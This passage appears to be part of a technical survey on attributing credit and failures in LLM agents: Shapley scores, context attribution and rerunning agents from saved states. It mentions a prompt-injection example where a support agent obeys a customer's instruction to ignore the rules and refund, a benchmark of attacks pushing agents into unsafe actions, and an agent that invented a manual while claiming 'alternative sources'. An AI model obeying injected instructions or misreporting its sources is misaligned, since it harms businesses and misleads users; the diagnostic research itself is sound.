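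Li and colleagues compare their Shapley-style scores with leave-one-out, which removes one item at a time and records how much the result drops. In skills with planted dependencies, leave-one-out gave a score of zero to each of two rules that did the same job, because either could replace the other. It counted the joint benefit of two complementary rules twice. On the OfficeQA benchmark, the skill's content raised the success rate by 0.198. The leave-one-out scores added up to 0.875, while the Shapley-style scores added up to 0.188. The closer match is only limited evidence for the Shapley-style scores, since the contributions for any ordering of the items must sum to nearly the whole gain.

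Editing the skills was a better test. An editor guided by the scores cut four skills to 69% of their length on average, and success rates changed by between −4.8 and +1.2 percentage points. The confidence intervals include losses of 5 to 14 points, although Li and colleagues call the compression lossless.

### AgentSHAP: rerunning an agent with fewer tools

Tools are easier to remove than stages of a pipeline, because an agent without a calculator can still answer. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) aims to identify which tools mattered for a given response. A log of tool calls doesn't show this, because an agent may call a tool often and make little use of the results.

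AgentSHAP gives the agent the same prompt several times with different subsets of its tools. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. v(S) is the similarity between the embeddings of the answer with the tools in S and the answer with all of them. Eight tools have 256 subsets. AgentSHAP always tests the removal of each single tool and samples about half of the remaining subsets, so one prompt takes about 130 runs.

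Horovicz tested it on GPT-4o-mini with eight tools from the API-Bank benchmark, including a calculator, a stock price service, Wikipedia search and a hotel booking tool. Each experiment used only some of them. With three tools and nine prompts, the scores from repeated runs had an average similarity of 0.945, where 1 means identical proportions. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the answer's similarity to the original by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools to three relevant ones, the expected tool scored highest for six of seven prompts.

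The contrast between 0.67 and 0.05 is close to circular because AgentSHAP computes its scores partly from runs with one tool removed, and the test also removes one tool and applies the same similarity measure. The experiment with irrelevant tools is more convincing because the expected tool was known in advance. But it used only seven prompts, and most people could guess that a request to multiply two numbers calls for the calculator.

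AgentSHAP's scores also measure how much a tool changes the answer, not whether it improves it. Suppose the stock price service returns last week's price. Without it, the agent would reply that it cannot find the price, so the answer would change completely and the faulty tool would get a high score. The score correctly identifies where the answer came from, but someone deciding which tools to keep might take it as a reason to keep this one. Conversely, two answers that differ only in one digit of the price presumably have very similar embeddings, so a tool that corrects the digit could get a low score. Defining v(S) by whether the answer is correct would solve both problems, but only for prompts with a known answer.

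Horovicz acknowledges that the method covers single prompts, not conversations in which a tool's importance changes. The method also gives no separate score for synergy between tools and ignores the order of calls. The airline agent's fare search, for example, is useful only before the booking, but both orders involve the same set of tools.

### Tracing contributions through one recorded run

Order matters even more when several agents work on each other's text. Suppose a fact-checker and an editor both revise a report. The fact-checker can catch a mistake the editor introduced only if it works after the editor, so v(S) has no single value for this pair until the analyst also specifies the order. Removing an agent may also change where the system sends a question next, and every later agent then responds to different text.

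For these reasons, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, derive the coalition values from one recorded run instead of rerunning subsets:

1. A grader compares the final output with a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points, and marks the statements that meet a criterion.
2. A language model traces each of these statements back through the run. At every step it decides whether an agent introduced the statement, carried it over from an earlier message or derived it from several earlier statements.
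3. Each step belongs to the agent that performed it, so the trace gives the sets of agents that are sufficient to produce the statement. If one sufficient set contains another, the method discards the larger one.
4. A coalition earns a criterion's points if it contains at least one sufficient set. The Shapley values of this game are the agents' shares.

In one of the paper's examples, four agents treat a 72-year-old patient with chest pain. Agent A extracts the signs and symptoms from the medical record. B uses these to diagnose a heart attack and work out that the patient needs half the usual dose of a blood thinner. C makes the same diagnosis directly from the record, and D writes the prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and the prescription 20.

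A and B together are enough for the diagnosis, and so is C alone. C therefore gets the credit in four of the six orders in which these three agents can join, all except the two where A and B both join before it. A gets the credit only in the order B, A, C, and B only in the order A, B, C. The prescription requires A, B and D. C's diagnosis makes no difference to the prescription, because A and B have to be present for the dose anyway.

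| Agent | Diagnosis | Prescription | Total share | Points lost if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 20 |
| B | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 20 |
| C | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 20 |

The shares add up to the 30 points the system earned. The last column shows leave-one-out scores for the same sufficient sets. These add up to 60, and C's score is zero because A and B also produced the diagnosis.

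Nobody ran this system with C alone. The method infers from the trace that C would still have made its diagnosis, and it gives no credit to an agent that could have made the diagnosis but didn't need to. Omissions are even harder to attribute, because a missing statement leaves nothing to trace. In one medical case, all three agents failed to advise clearly against cannabinoid patches, and the method assigned the whole penalty to one of them.

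Jiang and colleagues tested individual steps of their traces by removing the supposed sources of a statement from an agent's context and having the agent write its message again. The statement appeared 96% of the time with the sources and 2% of the time without them. The test confirmed 149 of 160 links, but it could not reveal links that the trace had missed.

The shares are more reproducible than the traces behind them. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the language model that does the tracing, the agents' ranking stayed similar, with correlations of at least 0.81. But for three of the four replacement models, the overlap with the original model's links was below 10%. This instability matters more for finding faults than for ranking agents, because the links are needed to see how a mistake entered the conversation.

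### The comparison with exhaustive Shapley values

To check the shares, Jiang and colleagues used 50 medical questions and three agents that worked on separate parts of each question before the system merged their answers. Order and routing made no difference in this design, so the ordinary Shapley value was well defined. The exhaustive baseline scored all seven non-empty subsets of agents, using about 96 model calls per question. The new method needed about 14, or 85.7% fewer, because it is designed to make one pass instead of seven.

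The method's rank correlation with the exhaustive Shapley values was 0.814, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model that estimated the shares directly. With four agents, the saving grew to 93.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.665. Some of the errors came from interpreting the rubric. For instance, two agents identified a parasitic skin disease, but the method credited only the one that called it a possibility, because the other had stated it as a fact.

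The results show that tracing can approximate the Shapley value when agents work independently. The method was developed for systems where order matters, but there is no agreed correct answer for those systems, so the results can't show that tracing gives the right shares of credit in them.

### Contribution and failure impact

Jiang and colleagues compared the shares with the damage each agent could do in workflows where agents build on each other's work. They inserted false information into one agent's work at a time and measured how far the system's score fell. Across four workflows with five agents each, the average correlation between shares and damage was 0.87 for medium and strong errors and 0.61 for weak ones. The average correlation was 0.81 when they removed agents instead.

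These correlations are less precise than they look, because each compares only five averages, one per agent. The fifth agent in every workflow only passed on the text, so it came last in both rankings. In the workflow for applying legal rules, the correlation for medium errors is 0.70 with this agent and 0.40 without it.

In some systems the two measures differed widely. The agent that wrote the safety advice in a medical workflow had 22% of the total share but caused 78% of the total loss when the researchers removed agents one by one. In another system, specialists did the analysis and a final agent only merged and formatted their work. The final agent's share was low, but corrupting it could make the score collapse. In a chain of five agents, corrupting almost any one of them badly damaged the result. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between an agent's privileges and its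 contribution.

An agent's Shapley share describes what it added to one run, but the damage it could do if it failed depends on what it is able to change. Although the formatting agent normally left the specialists' findings alone, it could overwrite all of them. A low share is therefore no evidence that an agent is harmless, so a developer deciding which agent needs the strictest safeguards should corrupt each one and measure the damage.

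### Shapley credit in training

Developers who train several agents together also have to divide credit for a joint result. If every agent receives the team's reward, training reinforces even agents that contributed nothing. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which two agents report the same correct finding and a third makes only wrong claims. A team reward gives all three the same amount, and rewarding individual success gives the first two full credit each for the same finding. Shapley values split credit for the finding between those two and lower the third agent's credit for each wrong claim.

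Calculating such credit for every training run takes a lot of compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, considers Shapley sampling intractable for teams of industrial size. Some methods therefore keep the Shapley name but use a simpler calculation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method in which a planner assigns tasks to workers. The paper describes each worker's credit as Shapley-based, but calculates it by leave-one-out, as the team's score minus the score with that worker's part masked.

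SHARP averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method, and the share of harmful worker calls fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. More than 80% of the calls still counted as neither useful nor harmful. Some may have been wasted, but leave-one-out also gives zero credit to each of two workers that found the same fact. Such errors may do little harm in training, which averages over many runs, but they could seriously mislead someone investigating a single failure.

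*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) again used leave-one-out, this time to measure how much language models add to a team. In 12 of 15 combinations of model group and type of teamwork, a model's performance on its own had no statistically significant relation to what it added.

Feng and colleagues then trained one model inside a team whose other members stayed fixed, and found that they didn't need the leave-one-out calculation. Their training method compares several attempts at the same question with the average attempt. Suppose the team scores 1 on one attempt and 0 on another, and would average 0.3 without the model. The model's leave-one-out credits are 0.7 and −0.3, which lie 0.5 above and below their average, just as the raw scores do. Subtracting the 0.3 changes nothing, so they rewarded the model for the team's result. This produced the best team member in 21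 of 24 settings and raised the team's score by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average, depending on the type of teamwork.

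## Tracing an agent's action to earlier steps in its history

An analyst can explain a single action from the record of one run by finding which earlier steps made that action likely. This avoids rerunning the system many times with tools or agents removed. The method is ordinary feature attribution, with a language model as the function and its input text as the features.

### Attribution on a language model

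A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes words, sentences or documents from the context (the model's input text) and measures how the probability of a text the model has already written changes.

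Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. Suppose the travel assistant that misread "3/4" is about to enter "4 March" in a booking form. If the model gives this text a probability of 0.90 with its notes in the context and 0.03 without them, the notes get a score of ln 0.90 − ln 0.03 = 3.4. A rise from 0.0003 to 0.009 would give the same score, so a high score doesn't mean the text became likely.

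ContextCite deletes random subsets of the sentences, computes the probability of the text after each deletion, and fits a linear formula to the log odds, whose weights are the sentences' scores. This resembles KernelSHAP, except that ContextCite samples all subsets with equal probability and uses a Lasso to set most weights to zero. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 rounds of deletion were enough because only two sentences mattered much.

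Attribution scores differ from citations, which point to text that supports a statement. If a model misreads a passage in its context, the context may contain no support for what the model writes, but attribution scores can still identify that passage.

An agent's context contains its instructions, the user's messages, stored memories, tool results and its own earlier replies. These are all inputs to its next action, so a single attribution can compare the influence of a memory from last week with that of a search result from a minute ago. The SHAP analysis of the airline runs couldn't do this because its only inputs were six labels from a judge. The analyst doesn't have to call any tools again but does need access to the model's probabilities. For agents built on closed models, researchers often use a smaller open model as a stand-in.

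### From steps to sentences

In January 2026, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, proposed a method with two levels. The first level finds influential steps. It reveals the history one step at a time and records how much each step raises the log-probability of the action, y:

incremental score of step i = log p(y | steps 1 to i) − log p(y | steps 1 to i − 1)

The scores from the second step on add up to the total change between the first step alone and the full history. This method uses only the order in which the steps happened, whereas a Shapley value would average over all possible orders.

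The second level scores the sentences within the most influential steps. It adds the loss in log-probability from deleting a sentence to the difference between the sentence alone and the full text. The full text's log-probability appears in both terms with opposite signs, so it cancels:

sentence score = log p(y | the sentence alone) − log p(y | all text up to the end of that step, except the sentence)

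The first term comes from a single sentence without instructions or a question, an input the agent would never receive. The model's output for such an input may not mean much, as with SHAP's mixtures of input and baseline.

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs of an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial assistant with instructions to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring step was the user's earlier comment that an expensive laptop had paid off, and the highest-scoring sentence was about earning $800 with it. In another run, the agent failed to find a report online, wrote a training manual about it anyway and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The highest score went to the user's request, which had described the report's findings in detail, and this gave a reason to doubt the agent's claim about its sources.

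To test the sentence level, Qian and colleagues asked five people to mark the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept those that all five marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the difference may be two answers. People may also be wrong about what influenced a model, as they were with the image classifiers. Qian and colleagues did not test the step level this way, so the evidence for it comes from the eight case studies.

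### A benchmark of 1,351 trajectories

In August 2026, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test of scores for whole steps, using 1,351 trajectories from three existing sets of agent tests. The actions to explain were 409 ordinary task actions, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals. Each trajectory has a label for the earlier step that was the main cause of the action. A tool call and its result count as one step.

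They compared incremental scoring with leave-one-out:

leave-one-out score of step i = [ log p(y | full history) − log p(y | full history without step i) ] / number of tokens in y

Dividing by the number of tokens does not change the ranking of steps within a trajectory. Overall, the labelled cause ranked first in 36.9% of cases with incremental scoring and 53.7% with leave-one-out. The table breaks down the 1,349 scored trajectories.

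| Action | Position of the labelled cause | Cases | Ranked first, incremental | Ranked first, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task action | preceding step | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary task action | further back | 292 | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | preceding step | 189 | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Unsafe action | further back | 342 | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | preceding step | 205 | 18.0% | 94.6% |
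| Refusal | further back | 204 | 12.7% | 44.6% |

The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because those histories usually contained only the system's instructions and the user's request.

Leave-one-out leads overall because it does better when the cause is in the preceding step. Summed across the rows, it found 92% of these causes, compared with 45% for incremental scoring. When the cause was further back, leave-one-out found 30% and incremental scoring 32%. A rule that always named the preceding step would have been right in 511 of the 1,349 cases, or 37.9%, slightly better than incremental scoring overall. An analyst who needs attribution because the cause is not obvious will mostly face cases where the cause is further back.

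Incremental scoring did better than leave-one-out on ordinary task actions, with 62.1% correct against 37.2%. Chen and colleagues write that these actions were easier than the others for both methods, but leave-one-out did worse on them than on any other kind of action.

Some unsafe actions have labels for contributing steps as well as the main cause. Leave-one-out ranked 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the action among its top three, depending on the source of the trajectories, but only 21% to 29% of the earlier steps through which the harmful influence had spread. Incremental scoring found more of these earlier steps in two of the three sources but none in the third.

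### When two messages contain the same information

Redundancy probably explains much of the reversal on ordinary tasks. The user's request comes early, and the agent's later messages and tool calls repeat its details, so deleting the request may have little effect on the action.

Suppose a customer states a travel date in one message and repeats it in the next. Let the value be 1 if the agent can book the right date and 0 if it cannot. Either message is enough, so the value is 1 unless both are missing. Leave-one-out gives both messages 0, as it did for the two redundant rules in an agent's skill. Incremental scoring gives the first message 1 and the second 0. The Shapley value averages each message's contribution over both possible orders. Whichever message is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets one half.

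The table adds the opposite case, in which one message contains the day and the other the month, so the agent needs both.

| Message | Leave-one-out | Incremental | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: first message | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either is enough: second message | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both are needed: first message | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both are needed: second message | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

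The messages together raise the value by 1 in both cases, but their leave-one-out scores add up to 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Incremental scores always add up to 1, but the order of the messages determines which one gets the credit. This may be why incremental scoring did so badly on refusals. If an earlier message had already made a refusal likely, the message labelled as the cause could add little.

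The Shapley value avoids both errors but does not distinguish the two cases, just as it did not distinguish lenders who refused applicants with either problem from lenders who refused only those with both. It also takes more computation, since a history of 23 steps has about 8.4 million subsets to evaluate. Leave-one-out needs 24 evaluations, one for the full history and one for each deletion.

A message can also repeat what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage from a programming manual. If the model has already learned the command, deleting the passage hardly changes the answer, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer. They compared the rankings from four attribution methods before and after training a model further on some of the same information.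 For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure of the methods. The low score is correct as a measure of whether this answer depended on the passage, but it would mislead someone who used it to discard evidence. Shapley values over the passages don't help, because the analyst can't remove the model's knowledge the way they can remove a passage.

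### One main cause for each action

Each trajectory in the benchmark has exactly one labeled main cause, but there is no single main cause when either of two messages would have been enough to produce the action. Chen and colleagues chose this format because they expected annotators to disagree more about an unordered set of causes. They acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations.

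Language models helped to produce the labels. The paper lists human review among its contributions, but its validation section describes only automatic format checks and review by a language model, after which a model re-annotates any labels that fail. As in the Bank of England staff test, a ranking that disagrees with the reference is not necessarily wrong. For example, if the label names the user's request but the agent has since copied that request into its plan, leave-one-out may correctly show that deleting the request has little effect.

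The right label for an action's source can also depend on the question. When an airline agent cancels a reservation, an auditor may want to know which policy allowed it or where the agent got the reservation number. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, each labeled with its own source (*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, 2026). Human reviewers flagged 17.6% of the labels because another source was also plausible, then agreed on one source for each.

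On the 1,041 questions in the main test, leave-one-out ranked the source first in 32% to 45% of cases, depending on which of three small models computed the probabilities. Incremental scoring did so in 0.1% to 26% of cases. Neither method received the question, which put both at a disadvantage because their rankings stayed the same whatever the auditor asked. With the model that produced the 0.1% result, incremental scoring still ranked the source in the top three 42% of the time. It may have usually ranked the opening step first, since that step's score may include the effect of having any context at all.

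Liu and colleagues incorporate the question by comparing the action with an alternative, such as proceeding without the reservation number. They compute the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for the two options and give extra weight to words related to the question. Their full system combines three small models and uses a fourth when their results differ. It found the source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was just given the history and the question.

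The results behind these averages varied widely by type of question. The system was better at finding the relevant policy, with 86% correct against 54%, but worse at finding where a value came from, with 37% against 68%. When it got the source of a value wrong, it chose a later repetition of the value 73% of the time. In one run, a shop's agent found a customer's postcode in an old order at step 12, used it to change another order at step 17 and entered it in the customer's account at step 18. The system named step 17 as the source of the postcode instead of step 12.

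### Following the sources backwards

An attribution of step 18 is likely to favour step 17, because step 17 contains the same postcode and comes immediately before it. But someone who suspects that the postcode is wrong needs to find step 12. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, call this problem provenance collapse and address it by repeating the attribution. They attribute the final statement to earlier turns, then attribute each of those turns to the turns before it, and so on until they reach something that came from the user or the system's instructions. When they reach a tool result, they go directly to the call that produced it.

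In the airline example, the agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single attribution gives the highest score to the previous turn, which confirms the cancellation but does not mention insurance. Repeating the attribution leads back to an earlier decision that the customer was eligible, then to the health reason the customer gave and the insurance entry in the reservation.

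Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 statements from two sets of conversations. With scores based on attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, a single attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and data set, while repeated attribution found 82% to 94%. Repetition also improved a method that only compared the wording of turns, from 59% to 81% on one data set and from 40% to 77% on the other, so much of the gain came from working backwards. Language models drew the reference graphs, and people checked samples and the cases where the models disagreed most.

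Their results also help explain why distant causes were hard to find in the benchmark of 1,351 trajectories. On one data set, a single attribution found 65% of the sources that were one link away and within four turns. It found 30% of those that were two or three links away and within four turns, and 32% of those that were one link away but at least ten turns back. A cause can therefore be hard to find because it is many turns back or because its influence passed through other steps, and the distances in the table combine the two.

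Repeated attribution would trace the travel assistant's booking back through its notes to "3/4". But each attribution explains one piece of text given the history recorded before it. If the analyst deletes the customer's message, the note the assistant wrote in response remains in the context and still makes the wrong booking likely. In a real run without that message, the assistant would not have written the note and might have asked for the date. Repeated attribution also doesn't show whether asking the customer to confirm the date at step 2 would have prevented the mistake, because the assistant never asked that question in the recorded run. To find out, the analyst has to change that step and rerun the assistant from there.

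## Rerunning an agent from a saved state to test what caused a failure

Developers usually look for the step that made a run fail by reading its transcript, or by having a language model read it. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by multi-agent systems, tests how well models do this. The best results at the time were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and only 14.2% for identifying the decisive step.

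The step that caused a failure is hard to find partly because it is defined by what would have happened if the system had acted differently. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows Who&When in defining a decisive error by an experiment, which replaces the action at one step with a feasible better one, leaves everything before it unchanged, and runs the system forward. If the task now succeeds, the step was a decisive error, and the earliest such step is the root cause. A model that only reads the transcript has to guess the result of this experiment, but we can also run the experiment and observe the result.

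### How well current models read transcripts

Newer models do much better on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 51% of the short runs, which average 9 steps. In the long runs, which average 29 steps, it named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. The best model on the long runs, Opus 4.8, found the step in 39%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, in which case the two models differ by one answer.

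*Who&When Pro*, from July 2026, is a far larger benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. These were made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then injecting an error, so the faulty step is known. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three models on the benchmark's 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

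But the injected errors can be recognised without any tracing. A simple word-based classifier that was given each step in isolation found the error in all 311 runs, and in 95% of 3,276 runs from another agent system. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step had recorded that the book was not there. The classifier found this error even though noticing it should require comparing the two steps.

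In almost every ALFAgent run, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error. Xu and Gao fine-tuned models on the benchmark's labels. These models scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. Their scores are probably more reliable, but a high score on these runs doesn't by itself show that a model can trace a failure.

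### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a causal model in which each action depends on what the agent has seen so far, plus chance. To test step k, the method does the following:

1. Restore what the agent had in front of it at step k, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all earlier messages.
2. Have the same model choose the action again, without changing anything it sees.
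3. Let the agent continue to the end, and record whether the outcome is bad.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run.

The analyst can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to a different model from step k onwards.

In Shah's example, a customer sends a support agent a message containing an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose the agent obeys such an instruction 60% of the time and always issues the refund once it has decided to.

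| Step chosen again | Bad outcomes in reruns | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| Decide to refund | 60% | −40 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order was harmless, but rerunning from that step has the same effect as rerunning from the decision, because the agent makes the decision again in both cases. The size of the effect therefore isn't enough to identify the cause. Shah instead picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the decision. Rerunning from a later step doesn't prevent the failure.

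This rule identifies the last step where the agent could have avoided the failure, which may not be the step where it made the mistake. Suppose the travel assistant that misread "3/4" would stop to confirm the date at step 7 in 10% of reruns. With enough reruns, the rule would identify step 7, although the misreading happened at step 1. With only ten reruns, there is a 35% chance that the assistant never confirms the date, and the rule would then identify an earlier step or none.

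Letting the agent choose again also cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. If the assistant always reads "3/4" as 4 March and never asks, every rerun fails and no step appears to have any effect. The analyst would have to force the correct date at step 1 to see that the misreading mattered.

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. To divide the blame, Shah computes Shapley values with the steps as players. The steps in a coalition S keep their original actions, the agent chooses the others again, and v(S) is the share of reruns that end badly. Shah tested this on an artificial model whose outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The reported total implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when chosen again. The coalition value is then 0.09 with neither step kept, 0.30 with one and 1 with both. Whichever step joins first adds 0.21 and the other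 adds 0.70, so each has a Shapley value of 0.455. The estimates from simulated runs were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for a third, irrelevant step. Rerunning from one step at a time would give 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, which add up to 1.61 when the total to divide is only 0.91.

Some coalitions would make little sense with a real agent. If the assistant searches for flights again but keeps its original booking, it may book a flight that the new search did not return. Similarly, SHAP may run a credit model on an applicant who could not exist.

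Shah checked the method on two artificial models with known causes and recovered the right answer in both. This shows that the calculations work, but not that the method finds the causes of failures in real agents.

### CausalFlow

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) look for a repair instead of having the agent choose again. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The method substitutes each one for the original step, recomputes the later steps and checks whether the task succeeds. A step scores 1 if any of its corrections works and 0 otherwise. If several work, the method keeps the smallest edit.

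Correcting a step and rerunning the agent from there can expose a mistake that the agent makes every time, because the correction can be something the agent would never have done itself. But a working correction shows only that the run could have been fixed at that step, not that the step was wrong. Someone could put the right date into the travel assistant's run at step 1, at step 3 or just before payment, and all of these steps would score 1. According to Bonagiri and colleagues, most repaired runs had only one or two steps where a correction worked.

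A single success is also weak evidence when chance affects the later steps. If an unchanged rerun would succeed 20% of the time, trying three useless corrections once each still gives a 49% chance of at least one success. Causal Agent Replay avoids this problem by comparing how often each outcome occurs over many reruns.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four sets of tasks: school mathematics, programming, difficult web searches and medical browsing. According to the main text, only the 201 programming repairs were tested by running them, and a model predicted the outcome of the rest. The appendix lists the mathematics repairs as executed too, which would bring the number tested to 374. A manual check of browsing repairs found that 91% were valid for the difficult searches and 86% for the medical tasks.

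The model that wrote the repairs also saw the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the repair rate for difficult searches fell by 21 percentage points. The rate with the answer included was only 21.9%, so if both experiments started from the same rate, almost no repairs would succeed without it. Some "repairs" may therefore have worked because they put the answer into the run. In programming, removing the answer slightly improved the results, presumably because the model can use tests to check whether its code works.

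In mathematics, the repairs raised accuracy from 75.0% to 88.1%, but the same model also reached 88.1% without CausalFlow's structured logging. A developer who only wants more correct answers may therefore gain nothing, although the repairs produce pairs of wrong and corrected steps that could be useful for training.

### Reruns of real coding agents

The strongest evidence on real agents comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They had an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 bug-fixing tasks from real software, eight times each. They took 47 failed runs from tasks the agent had solved in two to six of its attempts. At selected steps of each run, they restored the files and messages and let the agent continue 8 to 32 times. The share of these continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that step,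 so a fall in this share shows where the run went wrong.

In one run, the chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when a harmless-looking file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The largest fall in a run usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through, and mostly at steps where the agent was only reading.

Shen and colleagues also had four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) read the transcripts and name the first mistake. The agent's estimated chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps they named. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator flagged a mistake in only one of those 10 runs, but the estimated chance of success also did not fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that the annotator had labeled.

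Most of these steps had only 16 continuations before and after them, so the test would often miss a real fall of 10 percentage points. It should have detected most large falls, however, and it found a fall of at least 20 points at only 4 of 95 distinct steps.

Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest fall in the chance of success. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because even the full rerun procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations based on the measured runs. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success declined over several steps and no single fall made up half of the loss, so it may be wrong to ask for one faulty step in most of these runs.

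Even with good measurements, different rules can pick out different steps as the cause of a failure. The point after which the agent's chance of success was reliably below 15% came a median of six steps after the largest fall in that chance. Causal Agent Replay's rule is meant to find a step close to this later point, so it would often pick a later step than the one where the chance fell most.

The measurements did help in deciding when to restart a run. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting when a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed would raise the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the models identified would lower it by 3 to 8 points. This comparison favours the measurements because it assumes that restarts based on them never interrupt a run that would have succeeded, but counts such interruptions against the models. However, when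 the researchers restarted 30 failed runs eight times each, 39% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

Like choosing an action again, this approach cannot explain failures on tasks the agent never completes, because no step can lower a chance of success that is already zero. The agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of the 150 tasks. Developers may care most about these failures, but finding their causes requires changing something the agent would not change by itself.

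### The case for an executed counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want to make such tests a reporting standard. Researchers who blame an agent's failure on something in its history would have to freeze the run at that point, change only what they blame, continue with the same agent and compare the results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also accept evidence from a method that uses fewer resources, provided someone has checked it against such reruns. Having a model read the transcripts could qualify in principle, but results from the coding agents suggest that today's models would often fail the check.

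Their main argument is that a completed transcript can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They illustrate this with a collection of 24,000 runs that test whether malicious content can make agents act unsafely. In 84.9% of the runs where an attack succeeded, the malicious content arrived through the response of an online service. But 84.6% of all the tasks delivered it that way, so the figure mostly reflects how the benchmark was built and is little evidence that service responses are especially dangerous.

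They distinguish four ways to change a history: repairing its errors, attributing the same words to a different source, replacing a passage with neutral text of the same length, and inserting a new error. These changes can reveal influences that are hard to see in a transcript. In one experiment they cite, researchers changed only whether a wrong claim appeared as the model's own thought or came from a user, a tool or its memory. The rate at which models corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

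Editing the agent's history does not change anything outside it. If the travel assistant has already booked the flight, correcting its notes to April still leaves March in the airline's database. To measure the full effect of the misreading, the analyst has to restart from before step 1 or correct the booking as well. Leave-one-out scores on a fixed transcript also leave later events unchanged, so they do not meet the standard by themselves.

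### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

Any rerun depends on restoring the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random. A fixed program that knew the correct solution, rather than a language model, made the calls and repeated any that failed.

They verified each snapshot with a hash, a short code computed from the saved data that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. Five copies restored from each snapshot had identical hashes and then behaved identically in all 24 states. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

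The difference came from how the random failures were generated. A computer usually draws random numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting value, the seed. The original run had already used part of the sequence, but the restored copies started again at the beginning. The snapshot did not include the position in the sequence, so comparing hashes could not detect this. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, all 24 states matched the original run at both failure rates.

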